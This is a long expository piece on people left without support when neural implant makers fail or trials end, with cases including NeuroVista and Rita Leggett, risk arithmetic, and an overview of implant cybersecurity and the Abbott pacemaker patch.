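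Argus II users could at least keep using equipment that still worked, but people with a stimulator from Autonomic Technologies, a US company, lost access to the software that controlled it. The implant was developed for cluster headaches, which cause repeated attacks of extreme pain, usually around one eye. The company ran out of money in late 2019, leaving more than 700 people without the software, according to *Help in a technological no-man's land* (Russo, 2025), an article in the University of Basel's magazine.

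One of them, Markus Möllmann-Bohle, is an electrical engineer. His implant makes his attacks bearable, and he has kept it running himself with great effort. Few patients could do the same. Russo writes that for most users the device stopped working long ago and the severe pain came back.

A European doctor who implanted the device reported that patients who could not get simple spare parts had devastating attacks, according to *Leave No Patient Behind* (2020), an editorial in the trade publication Neurotech Reports.

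Neither account separates people who received the stimulator in a trial from those who received it as ordinary patients. At least some were probably ordinary patients, because Neurotech Reports describes a company whose therapy worked but whose business failed, and contrasts this with failed trials. Which group a person belonged to affects what the company owed them. For an ordinary patient, the main test in the definition by Okun and colleagues is whether reasonable support continued through the device's labelled lifetime. For a trial participant, much also depends on what the researchers said beforehand about access after the study.

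### Rescue by universities

NeuroControl, another US company, sold an implant that helped people with paralysed arms and legs to grasp objects. About 250 people had one and were happy with it. The company went out of business for financial reasons in 2001, which makes this one of the earliest documented cases. Russo writes that the closure left users without technical support.

Neurotech Reports gives a more hopeful account. Case Western Reserve University and the Cleveland FES Center, which specialises in electrical stimulation of nerves and muscles, supported NeuroControl's users for many years, though they had no obligation to. The two accounts are compatible if Russo is describing only the company's support. These users kept getting help because an institution had the right expertise and chose to use it.

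Something similar happened with BrainGate, a long-running BCI research programme. The company behind it, Cyberkinetics, failed, and Brown University, Massachusetts General Hospital and other non-profit institutions continued the work as BrainGate2. This is the closest precedent for a BCI company, and an encouraging one, but BrainGate's participants were volunteers in a small research programme. A university could not take over the hundreds of thousands of consumers that a merger with AI would eventually need.

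Nuvectra had many more users than any of these companies. About 3,000 people had its spinal cord stimulator for chronic pain when it went out of business in 2019. Neurotech Reports says many of them wondered who would support them in future, and Russo writes of a "state of uncertainty". All of them were at risk, but neither source reports how many lost their pain relief, so the number harmed could be much lower than 3,000.

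### When a trial fails but some participants improve

In all of these cases, users lost support because a business failed. Support can also end because a device did not do well enough in a trial, even when some participants feel much better.

Northstar Neuroscience made a stimulator, placed over the surface of the brain, to help people recover movement after a stroke. The device did well in two early rounds of trials, but in the third it showed no significant advantage over existing physical therapy. Jeffrey Balzer, a neurophysiologist who worked there, later recalled that a few patients had become "remarkably better", but that the device had not worked as well as the team expected.

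Northstar, which closed in 2009, had also been testing cortical stimulation for depression. Neurotech Reports writes that several participants in that trial had to have their devices removed even though they were getting good results. Their treatment ended because of the outcome of a separate stroke study.

The BROADEN trial tested deep brain stimulation for severe depression that other treatments had not helped. It targeted the subcallosal cingulate, a small region deep in the front of the brain that becomes more active when people are sad. In the first pilot study, in 2005, four of six patients had a lasting benefit. The researchers then enrolled 14 more, and 55% of participants were responding at the last follow-up, up to six years later, according to *Opportunities and challenges for the use of deep brain stimulation in the treatment of refractory major depression*.

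These results led St. Jude Medical, a large device company that is now part of Abbott, to start the BROADEN trial at several hospitals. *Closing the Loop on Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* reports that the trial missed its primary endpoint, the main measure of success chosen in advance. It closed without showing that the treatment worked. *Neuromodulation for treatment-resistant depression* reports that a randomised trial at a different brain target also failed, although earlier studies of that target had found that 53% of patients responded after a year.

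The early studies were open-label, so patients and doctors knew the stimulation was on. A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to the treatment or a comparison group. This comparison matters a great deal in depression, because people may improve for a time on their own, because they expect to, or because a research team is paying them close attention. *Closing the Loop* raises this last possibility about the original research group, whose patients received close attention during an intense protocol.

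A trial can fail even when a device helps a few people. Suppose researchers switch the device on in 30 people and leave it off in another 30. Five people in each group would have recovered anyway, and four more in the first group recover because of the device, making nine recoveries against five. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, so the trial fails. Four people are well because of the device, but nobody can tell which of the nine they are.

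BROADEN's target may have suited some brains better than others. Later work by the original group suggested that stimulation is effective at a point where several nerve pathways meet, which only sometimes lies at the location first chosen. If so, only some patients had electrodes in the right place, and averaging all the results would have hidden the benefit. But when *Closing the Loop* was published, no other group had confirmed the effect of stimulating that point. *Characterizing the therapeutic response to deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* finds clear and lasting benefit in small trials and none in the large industry-sponsored ones.

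A sponsor in this position has good reasons to stop. It cannot sell a treatment that has failed its main test, and it would be wrong to keep operating on new patients. But patients who have already had brain surgery to implant the device still need someone to maintain it, and those who feel better may relapse if the stimulation stops.

Okun and colleagues argue that a failed trial is not in itself abandonment. To avoid abandoning participants, they say, researchers must warn them beforehand that the trial could end, tell them when it does, and help them find other accepted treatments. Researchers should also make a reasonable effort to keep the device available to anyone it helps.

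Practice varies when neural implant trials end. *Consent in flux* describes a study of 23 researchers and 21 participants in such trials, which found no clear standard on whether participants should keep their devices or have them removed. The St. Jude case shows that choosing a financially strong company protects a user against bankruptcy but not against a disappointing result.

### How the cases compare

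The table sets out the cases in which a company closed, ran out of money or dropped its product.

| Company | People with the device | Why support ended | What users lost | Who helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second Sight | More than 350 (Argus II) | Low sales, a switch to Orion, then a cash crisis | Upgrades, reliable repairs and medical advice | Other users; the company and its successors, with limited spare parts |
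| Autonomic Technologies | More than 700 | It ran out of money | Control software and spare parts | One engineer repaired his own device |
| NeuroControl | About 250 | Financial failure | The maker's technical support | Case Western Reserve University and the Cleveland FES Center |
| Nuvectra | About 3,000 | Bankruptcy | The maker's support | Neither account names anyone |
| Northstar | Several (depression trial) | A failed stroke trial, then closure | The implant itself | Nobody: surgeons removed the devices |
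| Cyberkinetics | A small group of BrainGate volunteers | The company failed | The company's backing | Brown University, Massachusetts General Hospital and others |

In most of these cases, users lost the software, the spare parts or the people who understood the device; the implants had not all failed at once. The two clearest rescues came from universities and hospitals that already had the expertise. Commercial buyers did less for existing users. Second Sight's technology changed owners repeatedly, but the buyers wanted Orion or a stock-market listing, and the retinal implants brought in no new money.

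The four companies with a known number of users had about 4,300 between them. That total can't be used to calculate the chance that a neural implant will lose its support, because the number of people who have a neural implant is unknown. The total is also rough, because it counts everyone who received a device. Harris told Science Friday that some Argus II users had already had theirs removed, and that nobody knew how many still had one. The list of cases is also incomplete, omitting, for example, NeuroVista, which became insolvent in 2013 after testing a brain implant in people for the first time.

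The known cases probably give a misleading picture of the average patient's risk. Reporters look for companies that have collapsed and have little reason to write about a stimulator that a clinic has maintained for 20 years. Strickland points out that most brain implants on the market come from large, established companies such as Medtronic. Someone with a Medtronic stimulator for Parkinson's disease therefore probably faces a lower risk than these cases suggest. The companies developing BCIs are mostly young and depend on investors' money, as Second Sight did, so their users may face a higher risk.

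No registry follows people with neural implants across manufacturers and records who loses support. The review *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* reports that safety evidence on implanted BCIs is hard to combine because some participants appear in more than one study and long-term follow-up is incomplete. According to *Tracking and Failure Analysis of Explanted Neuromodulation Devices*, surgeons have no standard way to return removed devices to the manufacturers, who are best placed to work out what went wrong.

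The FDA keeps a public database of problems with medical devices, and Strickland and Harris searched it for the Argus II. Many of the reports are voluntary, and some contain errors or repeat one another. The agency also had a long-term study of 30 people with the implant. The reporters requested it under freedom of information law in May 2021 and had not received it more than a year later.

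## Why is an implant hard to keep running, replace or give up?

Most of the implants in these cases still worked when their makers closed or moved on. Their users struggled anyway, partly because of vendor dependence, which means they relied on one company for parts, software, expertise and permission. They also could not easily switch or give up their implants, because removing or replacing one means surgery, expense and the loss of whatever it does for them. Users are locked in when these burdens force them to accept the supplier's terms.

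### How one company becomes indispensable

Suppose a man's spinal cord stimulator stops relieving his pain three years after its maker closed. His clinic needs that maker's own programming unit to find out why. If the clinic still has a working unit, it may trace the problem to a broken lead. It then needs a new lead with the right connector, and if only that company made them, the clinic has to find someone who kept spares.

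An engineer who knows how to fix a fault in an implant's software might have no legal right to do so. Saver and Saver explain that patents, copyrights and licences can cover single components or the whole device, so users may need permission from the maker or a component's supplier before anyone changes the device. A company in financial trouble has a reason to refuse, because its intellectual property may be its most valuable remaining asset, and creditors and buyers will want it free of other people's claims.

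Autonomic Technologies, which made the headache implant, would not let users adjust the implant's protected software. That changed only when another company bought the intellectual property and the FDA gave the device "breakthrough" status, which is meant to speed up the review of promising devices. The change seems to have come too late for many users.

US law also makes the manufacturer responsible for much of the monitoring of a device. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and major malfunctions to the FDA, which can also order them to keep studying an implant after approval. Hospitals must report such events too, but individual doctors and patients do not have to. Once the manufacturer is gone, the FDA has no one it can order to do a study. Flaws can take a long time to emerge. Saver and Saver cite an analysis of recalled neural implants in which an average of 15 years passed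 between approval and the start of the recall. Another company making compatible parts would presumably have to take on a manufacturer's duties for a market of a few hundred or a few thousand people.

Somebody also has to pay for an implant's upkeep, and insurers generally exclude experimental treatments. Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older and disabled people, may cover some routine costs of a trial but not the experimental device. FDA approval doesn't always solve the problem, because an insurer may refuse to pay for the upkeep of a new kind of implant until there is more evidence that it works. Under the consent forms of many trials, according to Foulkes and colleagues, participants who want to keep their device must ask their insurer to cover the upkeep, and pay for it themselves if the insurer refuses. Many of these people have been too ill to work and live on disability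 benefits. The news agency UNB reported in 2025 that an operation to replace one battery can cost more than $15,000.

Sponsors who do offer help may offer too little. When the BROADEN depression trial ended, 44 participants who thought the stimulation had helped them asked to keep it. The company had agreed at the outset to pay for either surgical removal or a rechargeable battery, but not for maintenance or further operations. Some of the 44 could not afford these, so the battery was of limited use to them.

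Finally, the man with the broken lead needs a surgeon and a technician who know his device. Even adjusting a neural implant's settings or changing its battery often takes specially trained staff, and there may be none within reach, or none that his insurance will pay for. Some people have moved house to join a trial. When a lead investigator takes a job at another institution, the original hospital can lose the study's funding, and participants can lose their care.

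People with pacemakers are in a much better position. Saver and Saver write that most hospitals with a cardiology department can give them the technical support they need, so a patient who moves to another city can expect to find help there. But Hansson (2021), in *The ethics of explantation*, reports that the major manufacturers bring out a new model every six to twelve months, often with minor features that use up the battery. He suggests that they may not build pacemakers to last as long as they could, because longer-lasting ones would earn them less.

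If BCIs became as common as pacemakers, people who could service them would probably become common too. Users might then depend less on scarce specialists than today's trial participants do, at least if billions of people merged with AI. But having more users would not make the software more open or oblige a company to keep supporting an old model.

### What it costs to leave

Someone whose implant has lost support can keep it running until it fails, have it switched off and left in place, have it removed, or have it replaced. Most trial participants keep a deactivated implant after the trial ends, according to Foulkes and colleagues. Implants from failed companies also tend to stay in people's bodies, because removal is too expensive or too risky, or because doctors consider it unnecessary (Implant Register's *The human cost of neurotechnology failure* (2022)).

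Removal can be more dangerous than the original operation if the device has become embedded in delicate tissue or set off an immune reaction. The usual risk is hard to estimate. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil et al., 2025) reviewed 100 publications and found infection rates from 1.6% to 46.7%. In 44 of the studies, "explantation" could also mean a repair, a new battery or a reimplantation, so the figures are not limited to people who gave up their implants for good. Two thirds of the publications concerned deep brain stimulation and only seven concerned BCIs.

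Removal can also be irreversible. Hansson describes a woman with a cochlear implant in one ear who asked surgeons to remove it to strengthen her identity as a member of the Deaf community. They warned her that she could never have another in that ear, and that bone growth had ruled out an implant in the other. They offered to switch it off, or to remove only part of it so that she could change her mind later. She refused both options, and after long consultations they removed it. People who lose their implants because a company has failed may face the same permanent consequences without having chosen them.

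Replacing an obsolete spinal cord stimulator costs about $40,000, an estimate Saver and Saver take from Drew's *Nature* feature *Abandoned* (2022). Some people with these stimulators need more surgery even when the maker is still in business. *A stimulating tale about spinal cord implants for managing chronic pain* used claims to five private Australian health insurers and found that 1,011 of the 4,361 people with a permanent stimulator, or 23%, had at least one further operation. The University of Sydney's *Spinal cord stimulators found to be costly and ineffective* (2025) reports that the median time before further surgery, among those who needed it, was only 17 months, and that a permanent implant cost the insurer about 55,000 Australian dollars.

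That study did not test whether the stimulators relieved pain. Its first author, Caitlin Jones, says other evidence suggests they don't. If she is right, some patients are paying for repeated operations on a device that does them little good. An implant can be hard to give up simply because it is already in the body.

A new device and its user also need time to adapt to each other. With a BCI, someone has to refit the decoder's weights for the new electrodes. The new implant may also work less well than the old one. Hansson notes that people with old cochlear implants in both ears can limit this risk by replacing only one, but someone with a single brain implant doesn't have that option.

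Stopping stimulation can itself be dangerous, because symptoms may return worse than before. Foulkes and colleagues cite reports of this rebound in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder and essential tremor. A former participant in a depression trial said of her device, "If this turns off, I get sick again." In the worst cases reviewed by Vooijs and colleagues, a few people with Parkinson's disease lost control of basic functions such as heart rate and blood pressure after their deep brain stimulators were removed, and nearly died in intensive care.

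These harms apply mainly to devices that stimulate the brain. An implant that only records can't cause this kind of withdrawal, but its user can still come to depend on what it does. In the Dobelle project, which ran from about 1975 to 2005, surgeons placed electrodes on the visual cortex of blind volunteers. Stimulation produced spots of light, which some volunteers learned to use to find objects or their way around. Some had paid up to $200,000 to take part. When the devices failed or the study ended, Hansson writes, they felt a profound loss.

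### NeuroVista and Rita Leggett

The best-documented case of attachment to an implant involves one that only recorded brain activity. The Seattle company NeuroVista wanted to warn people with epilepsy of coming seizures. Doctors at three epilepsy centres in Melbourne chose 15 patients for the first human trial. Patient 14 was Rita Leggett, a 49-year-old mother of four who had lived with severe epilepsy since early childhood. During one seizure she had fallen down stairs and broken her jaw so badly that surgeons rebuilt it with a piece of her rib. No drug had controlled her seizures. The ethicist Frederic Gilbert is quoted in the Miami Herald's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* as saying that she could not go to the supermarket alone before the trial.

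She had the operation in November 2010. According to the New Yorker article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, the surgeon laid a silicone strip with 16 electrodes across the surface of her brain and ran wires under the skin to a unit in her chest. The unit sent the recordings by radio to a device about the size of two flip phones, which she always had to keep with her. It lit up red and beeped when a seizure was likely.

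The first recordings from the trial resembled neither normal brain activity nor epilepsy, and the researchers nearly gave up. They eventually realised that the recordings showed the brain's reaction to the surgery, which settled down after a couple of months. Once they had recorded about half a dozen of Leggett's typical seizures, they could tune the algorithm to her brain. The process took months, and the tuned algorithm was useful only to her.

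Her first warning came at the hairdresser's, near her home. She had been told to expect about 15 minutes' notice, enough time to get home and into bed. She later began taking medication whenever the red light came on, which worked fast enough that she stopped having seizures. The system worked remarkably well for three of the ten people who completed the trial, including her.

Leggett came to think of the device as a partner. "We were calibrated together," she said. "We became one." Musk hopes to create a similar feeling with a very fast connection. But Leggett's device only ever sent her a coloured light and a beep, so bandwidth can't explain her sense of union. It most likely came from years of relying on warnings that proved right. That bond gave her no control over the device's future, which was up to its maker.

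NeuroVista spent $70 million on the technology and the trial, then could not find enough new investors. In 2013 Leggett's neurologist told her that the company had closed and the implant would have to come out. Saver and Saver report that her husband offered to buy it but NeuroVista refused, partly because it contained proprietary parts. The research team let her keep it for as long as they could. After the removal she went home feeling that she had left part of herself behind, and nobody offered her counselling. Six years later she cried when the New Yorker's reporter asked about it.

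### What six participants said

In 2015 Gilbert tracked down Leggett, the last of six trial participants he interviewed. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. Gilbert's team recorded about six hours of conversation with five of the participants and exchanged emails with the sixth. They asked open questions from a prepared guide, transcribed the answers, and grouped them under three themes: living with epilepsy, the sense of control, and the sense of self. Gilbert preferred this method to standard questionnaires, which he felt missed what was particular to each person.

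Four of the six said the device had given them more confidence or control. One of them, Patient 1, felt able to take up activities such as cricket, but did not think the device had changed him as a person. Patient 4 ignored the warnings and carried on as usual. Patient 6, who is clearly Leggett, said "With this device I found myself," and was the only one to describe the device as becoming part of her.

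Patient 3's epilepsy had begun when she was 16, and she had coped by pretending it didn't exist. The device was "always beeping and always red", which made her feel that she was ill all the time and had no control over what she did. She became severely depressed. Her account matches that of Hannah Galvin, a former dancer who spoke to the New Yorker under her own name. Galvin's device was correctly predicting as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, most of which she and her doctors hadn't known about. She was greatly relieved when surgeons removed it.

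In *Narrative Devices*, Postan (2020) offers one possible explanation for why such similar information could have such different effects. On her account, people build their identities by telling themselves a story about who they are, and information about their brains can help them make sense of that story or undermine it. Leggett had always seen epilepsy as an enemy, so the warnings helped her fight it. Galvin had kept epilepsy out of her story, and the red light made that impossible.

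Gilbert and colleagues use the term "self-estrangement" for both a feeling of powerlessness, as in Patient 3, and an inflated sense of one's own abilities. They quote Patient 6, who felt that nothing could stop her, as an example of the second. Leggett would probably not have called this estrangement, since she thought the device had helped her find her true self. The researchers acknowledge that people can become estranged from their old selves without noticing, and that interviews cannot establish how accurately people describe themselves.

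This evidence is detailed but limited. It leaves out nine of the 15 people in the trial, and Gilbert has noticed in other first-in-human trials that he sometimes stops hearing from patients who did badly. Leggett was remembering a device she had lost two years earlier, which may have affected her memories. Two of the paper's four authors had also helped to run the trial. But the interviews do refute the claims that people inevitably bond with a device connected to their brain and that they always regard it as just a tool. Doctors could not have relied on either assumption, and one of the paper's recommendations is that it may be right to refuse an implant to people who already struggle to accept their illness.

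### Was the removal forced?

Leggett did not want to lose the implant, but writers disagree about how to describe its removal. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, draw on interviews with one participant over six years. They report that she gained new abilities to act and decide, was "robbed" of them when the implant was removed, and suffered lasting trauma afterwards. They see this as possible evidence that her rights were violated. *Non-voluntary BCI explantation* examines which rights these might be, including mental integrity and psychological continuity. It argues that one could reasonably regard the device as part of her mind or as an outside support for it, and asks whether the moral verdict depends on which view one takes.

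There was also a sound medical reason for removing the implant. If a lead broke, the battery failed or the site became infected, the company would not be there to help. Infection is a common problem with neural implants, and 67 of the 100 publications reviewed by Vooijs and colleagues mention it as a reason for removing a device. A responsible doctor might well decide that operating while the experts were still available was safer than waiting for an emergency.

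Both descriptions can be accurate. Removing the implant was defensible once nobody would maintain it, but nobody would maintain it because the money had run out, and Leggett had no influence over that. Some writers in the review use the term "forced explantation" because patients may feel unable to challenge a decision that doctors present as a medical necessity. Leggett could perhaps have kept the implant switched off, as many trial participants do, but then she would have had the risks of an implant without the warnings.

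Hansson proposes a principle that would have strengthened Leggett's position. He argues that an implant that does the job of a natural organ should count as part of the patient's body, so that nobody else can claim it, until it is removed and becomes an ordinary object again. This works well for a pacemaker or a cochlear implant. Whether it covers Leggett's device is less clear, because no natural organ predicts seizures. The principle would fit even less well with an AI that did things no human brain can do.

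Participants in such trials usually agree in advance to what will happen at the end, but many don't remember what they agreed to. Saver and Saver describe a study in which about a third of participants, asked within a few weeks of the consent discussion, could not recall hearing anything about access to the device after the trial. The proportion was about the same six months later.

*Consent in flux*, a 2026 article by two legal scholars in China, argues that even perfectly informed consent may not be enough. In its view, a person can validly agree before the operation to have the implant put in and later taken out, but the agreement to removal can stop counting once they have come to depend on the implant and experience it as part of themselves. This is because nobody can know beforehand what living with the device will be like.

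Many other medical experiences, such as childbirth, a mastectomy or psychiatric care, can also change people in ways they could not have foreseen. The article accepts this and limits its claim to cases where a device connects directly to the brain, the person has come to depend on it long term and feels it is part of the self, and removing it would take away some of their ability to act. It recommends that researchers ask participants for consent again at intervals, that ethics committees keep reviewing their cases, and that leaving a study should not automatically mean agreeing to surgery. The argument is philosophical, with Leggett as its main example, and adds no new evidence about how many users come to feel as she did.

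These reforms would have let Leggett refuse the operation, but they would not have provided anyone to replace the battery. A right to keep an implant is of little use unless somebody has also arranged the money, parts and technical information to maintain it.

Leggett's experience also shows a problem with the merger proposal, which is that the more successful a merger is, the more a person has to lose by ending it. Someone who feels that an implant is part of them will accept much worse terms from its supplier before giving it up than someone who barely notices it. Musk's design aims for the closest possible union, so it would also tie users most strongly to their supplier.

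### The chance of losing support over 40 years

A person who received an implant at 30 might want to use it until they were 70 or older. Even if the risk of losing support is small in any one year, it adds up over that time. Call the yearly probability h. The chance of still having support after one year is 1 − h, and after T years, if the risk stays the same and each year is independent of the last, it is:

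chance of keeping support = (1 − h)ᵀ

If h is 2% and T is 40, the chance of keeping support throughout is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, so the chance of losing it at some point is about 55%. If h is 5%, the chance of loss is 87%.

Sometimes another organisation takes over, as Case Western Reserve University did for NeuroControl's users. If that happened after half of all failures, a 5% yearly risk of loss would fall to 2.5%, and the risk over 40 years would fall from 87% to 64%.

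| Yearly chance of losing support | Lost within 10 years | Lost within 20 years | Lost within 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 55% |
| 2.5% (5%, with half of failures rescued) | 22% | 40% | 64% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 87% |

These yearly rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured the real ones, which surely differ from company to company. The risk will also change over time, since a young company may become safer as its sales grow, and several companies may fail together when investors lose interest. The calculation also overstates how much successors help, because it treats every takeover as a full rescue. Second Sight's users lost most of their support even though the company had successors.

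The result is mainly useful for estimating how reliable a supplier would need to be. To keep the chance of losing support over 40 years below 10%, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.26%, or roughly one in 380. Few technology companies could credibly promise that. If the risk were 5% a year, more than half of users would lose support within 15 years, the average time it took for the recall of a flawed neural implant to begin.

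Musk's version of the merger depends on two services continuing, the implant and the AI in the cloud. If each had an independent 2% chance of ending in any year, the chance of losing at least one within 40 years would be about 80%. One company could provide both, which would remove some of that risk but leave the user dependent on that company for both.

The AI would probably change far more often than the implant. AI companies release new models every few months and commonly withdraw old ones after a few years. If each model lasted two years, a person who kept the same electrodes for 40 years would be connected to 20 different AIs. Pacemaker makers also replace their models quickly, but a patient's old pacemaker keeps working after a new one goes on sale. An AI model that runs on a company's servers stops working for everyone when the company switches it off.

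Each new model might interpret the user's brain signals differently, or give different advice in the same situation. Leggett's system needed months of recordings before it could make useful predictions, and she then spent years learning to trust it. Someone who had merged with an AI might have to start that process again every two years, on a date the company chose.

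## Who fixes security flaws in an implant, and what happens when nobody does?

Software updates can unsettle someone who relies on an implant, but the software becomes dangerous if nobody maintains it. Most software contains mistakes, and some of them let outsiders read data or send commands without permission. These flaws are usually fixed with a patch, a change to the software of a device already in use. For most implants, only the maker can supply one.

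*Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers mostly at Yale University, reports that early BCIs ran on chips built to do a single job in a loop, which gave intruders little to attack. Newer BCIs are more like personal computers. They store data, transmit it in real time and accept new software after surgery, and an intruder could exploit each of these features.

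### What an intruder could reach

An intruder does not have to start with the implant, because several other pieces of equipment communicate with it:

- The implant holds the settings and sometimes recordings of brain activity. Anyone who could replace its software would control everything it does.
- The radio link carries data and commands. Someone nearby might listen in or imitate a trusted device. Schroder and colleagues note that older medical devices treat anyone who manages to connect as authorised.
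- The user's phone or computer may run the decoder and pass updates to the implant. It also runs other apps, which have flaws of their own.
- The clinician's programming unit has permission to change the stimulation, so a stolen or infected one is dangerous.
- The company's servers may store many users' recordings and send updates to all their implants. A break-in there could affect every user at once.

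One possible result is a loss of privacy. *Mind the gap* (2025), an article on the ethics of BCI trials, reports that it may be possible to extract someone's PIN from brain activity recorded through the scalp. An intruder could also disable the device. People can usually reset medical equipment outside the body, but fixing a disabled implant may require surgery.

The intruder might instead make the device do something its user did not intend. A hijacked stimulator could deliver harmful pulses. A hijacked BCI could move a cursor to the wrong place or speak words its user never chose, and other people would think the user had said them.

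An attacker could alter what the user sees or hears so that the decoder misreads the resulting brain activity. This requires no connection to the device. Schroder and colleagues consider this kind of attack the main risk for now. An ordinary patch may not stop it, because the decoder may need retraining to recognise the misleading signals.

### Brainjacking in theory and in practice

Pycroft and colleagues (2016) used the word "brainjacking" for taking control of someone's brain implant without permission. *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* (2018) describes two versions. In a blind attack, the hacker knows nothing about the patient and switches the stimulator off or turns it up high enough to damage tissue. In a targeted attack, the hacker uses knowledge of the patient's illness and the position of the electrodes to produce a particular effect.

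*Cybersecurity of brain–computer interfaces* (2022), a German-language article, lists pain, altered emotions and loss of impulse control among the possible effects of an attack. It places attacks that steer a person's thoughts in the distant future.

In demonstrations, researchers have hijacked other medical devices, taking remote control of an insulin pump in 2011 and running malicious software on a pacemaker in 2018. But the 2018 brainjacking article called an attack on a deep brain stimulator "currently hypothetical". Seven years later, Schroder and colleagues cited more experiments but no patient whom a hacker had harmed through a neural implant.

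Criminals have attacked hospitals, however. In 2020 ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, forced a German hospital to send patients elsewhere. An implant user today is probably more likely to suffer from an attack like that than from brainjacking. If ransomware shut down the clinic or the maker's servers, nobody could reprogram the implant until those systems were working again.

The lack of known attacks is only mildly reassuring. Few people have BCIs, so criminals have had little to gain, and a successful attack might look like an ordinary fault. Xing and colleagues recommend that the team check a BCI's connections, power and software when its signal changes unexpectedly. But the team might be unable to tell tampering from a bug unless the system had logged who connected and what they changed.

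Schroder and colleagues expect most patients to face unskilled, opportunistic attackers, and prominent people to face more targeted attacks. With no attacks to count, this is a judgement about a hypothetical typical patient. They also warn that a flaw in a widely used BCI could expose millions of people at once. Musk's plan would create this risk because it involves billions of users.

### How a patch reaches an implant

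Repairing an implant takes much more than writing a few lines of code. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's current guidance for makers, covers most of the steps:

1. Discovery. The maker, a supplier or an outside researcher finds a flaw. The maker checks its software bill of materials, a list of every software component in the device, to see which models contain it.
2. Repair. Engineers change the code and rebuild the program. They need the original source code and the tools used to build it, so the FDA recommends preserving both, along with test equipment.
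3. Testing. They check that the patch closes the hole without altering the treatment. Users may have several versions of the software, and the patch has to work on all of them.
4. Regulatory review. A change to the encryption, the login system or the update process may need the FDA's permission first.
5. Signed delivery. The maker adds a digital signature, which it creates with a secret private key. The implant uses a matching public key to check that the update is genuine and that nobody has altered it.
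6. Recovery. If the radio link fails halfway through, the implant needs a safe mode and a way back to working software.

Schroder and colleagues want implants to be able to return to an earlier, stable software version when an update goes wrong. The FDA advises against allowing this unless safety requires it, because an attacker could reinstall an old version and exploit a flaw that the maker had fixed. As one solution, the FDA suggests that the maker sign a separate permission each time an implant needs to go back.

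A company that has closed can't do most of this. Even one that survives, as Second Sight did, would struggle after selling its equipment and losing its experts.

### The Abbott pacemaker update

The best-documented large-scale patch of an implant was for pacemakers. In 2016 the security firm MedSec found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical, which had sponsored the BROADEN depression trial. MedSec bet that St. Jude's share price would fall and then published its findings, according to The Register's *Pacemaker patch passes probe by Food and Drug Administration* (2017).

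Abbott took over St. Jude in January 2017, and a patch for the home monitoring unit came out that month. A patch for the pacemakers followed in August, about a year after the first warnings.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published the details in *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017). An attacker could bypass the pacemaker's check on who was sending commands, or drain its battery by repeatedly waking its radio. Two of the models also transmitted patient information without encryption. The attacker would have needed considerable skill and would have had to be close to the patient.

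About 465,000 people in the United States had an affected pacemaker. The FDA classed the update as a recall, although nobody needed their pacemaker removed. It was the agency's first recall over a cybersecurity risk, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in medical regulation.

Patients could not install the update at home. A clinician held a wand over the pacemaker for about three minutes while it paced the heart at a steady 67 beats a minute. The FDA's safety notice, reprinted in CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*, gave failure rates from the company's earlier updates. The last column applies those rates to all 465,000 pacemakers:

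| Possible failure | Rate in earlier updates | Expected number in 465,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| The pacemaker goes back to its old software | 0.161% | About 750 |
| It loses its programmed settings | 0.023% | About 107 |
| It stops working completely | 0.003% | About 14 |

The FDA knew of no patient whom a hacker had harmed through these flaws, so doctors had to weigh the small known risk of a failed update against the unknown risk of an attack. Leaving aside milder failures, if losing the pacemaker during an update is as bad as a successful attack, the update is worth having when the chance of such an attack over the pacemaker's remaining life is greater than 0.003%, or about one in 33,000. A failed update could be an emergency for someone whose heart can't beat properly without pacing, so the FDA suggested updating these patients' devices in a facility that could provide temporary pacing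 and a replacement.

In April 2018 the FDA approved a similar patch for Abbott's implanted defibrillators, which can't deliver a life-saving shock during an update. Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reported that doctors had updated about 406,000 pacemakers and defibrillators by late 2019. Complications followed 0.032% of the updates, or roughly 130, and about 16 patients needed more surgery. Some of those operations were due to an existing hardware fault.

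These results suggest that the patch was safe, but after two years it had reached only about a quarter of Abbott's active heart devices, even though Abbott was a large company with a sales force, a telephone hotline and equipment in clinics. The share still at risk was smaller than three quarters, because some of the other devices were new enough to have come with the repair already installed.

Security is only one reason to want an implant that accepts new software. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA details Class I recalls for more than 1 million pacemakers* describes a battery-related fault in Boston Scientific's pacemakers that regulators linked to more than 800 injuries and two deaths. That fault hurt far more people than any known attack on an implant has. The company later offered a software update.

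If a BCI had the same rate of complete failure as Abbott's earlier pacemaker updates and received one update a month for 40 years, the chance that an update would disable it at some point would be:

1 − (1 − 0.00003)⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 1.4%

The failure rate for updates might be lower with a better design or higher with a more complicated device. With a billion users, a rate of 0.003% would mean that each update disabled 30,000 implants.

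### Who holds the signing key

An implant that can't accept updates keeps its flaws for as long as it stays in the body. An updatable implant will install anything with a valid signature, which gives great power to whoever holds the signing key. The 2022 German article lists manipulated updates among the ways an attacker could take control of a BCI. The key holder could also add or remove features for commercial reasons.

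If an implant can't accept software updates, its maker's bankruptcy leaves the software as it was, flaws included. But users lose the people who looked for new flaws and sent out warnings, so they may never hear about the next flaw. If they do, they can ask a clinic to switch the implant off, have it removed, or accept the risk.

For users of the implant that accepts updates, much depends on what happens to the key:

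| What happens to the key | Can users still get repairs? | Who could misuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone destroys or loses it | No, the implant becomes a fixed one | Nobody, unless an attacker works it out |
| A buyer acquires it with the company's other assets | Yes, if the buyer has the staff and tools and chooses to help | The buyer |
| A thief or former employee copies it | Perhaps, but users can no longer trust a signature | Anyone who obtains a copy |
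| An independent body holds it | Yes, if someone pays engineers to write the patches | The body, or anyone who breaks into it |

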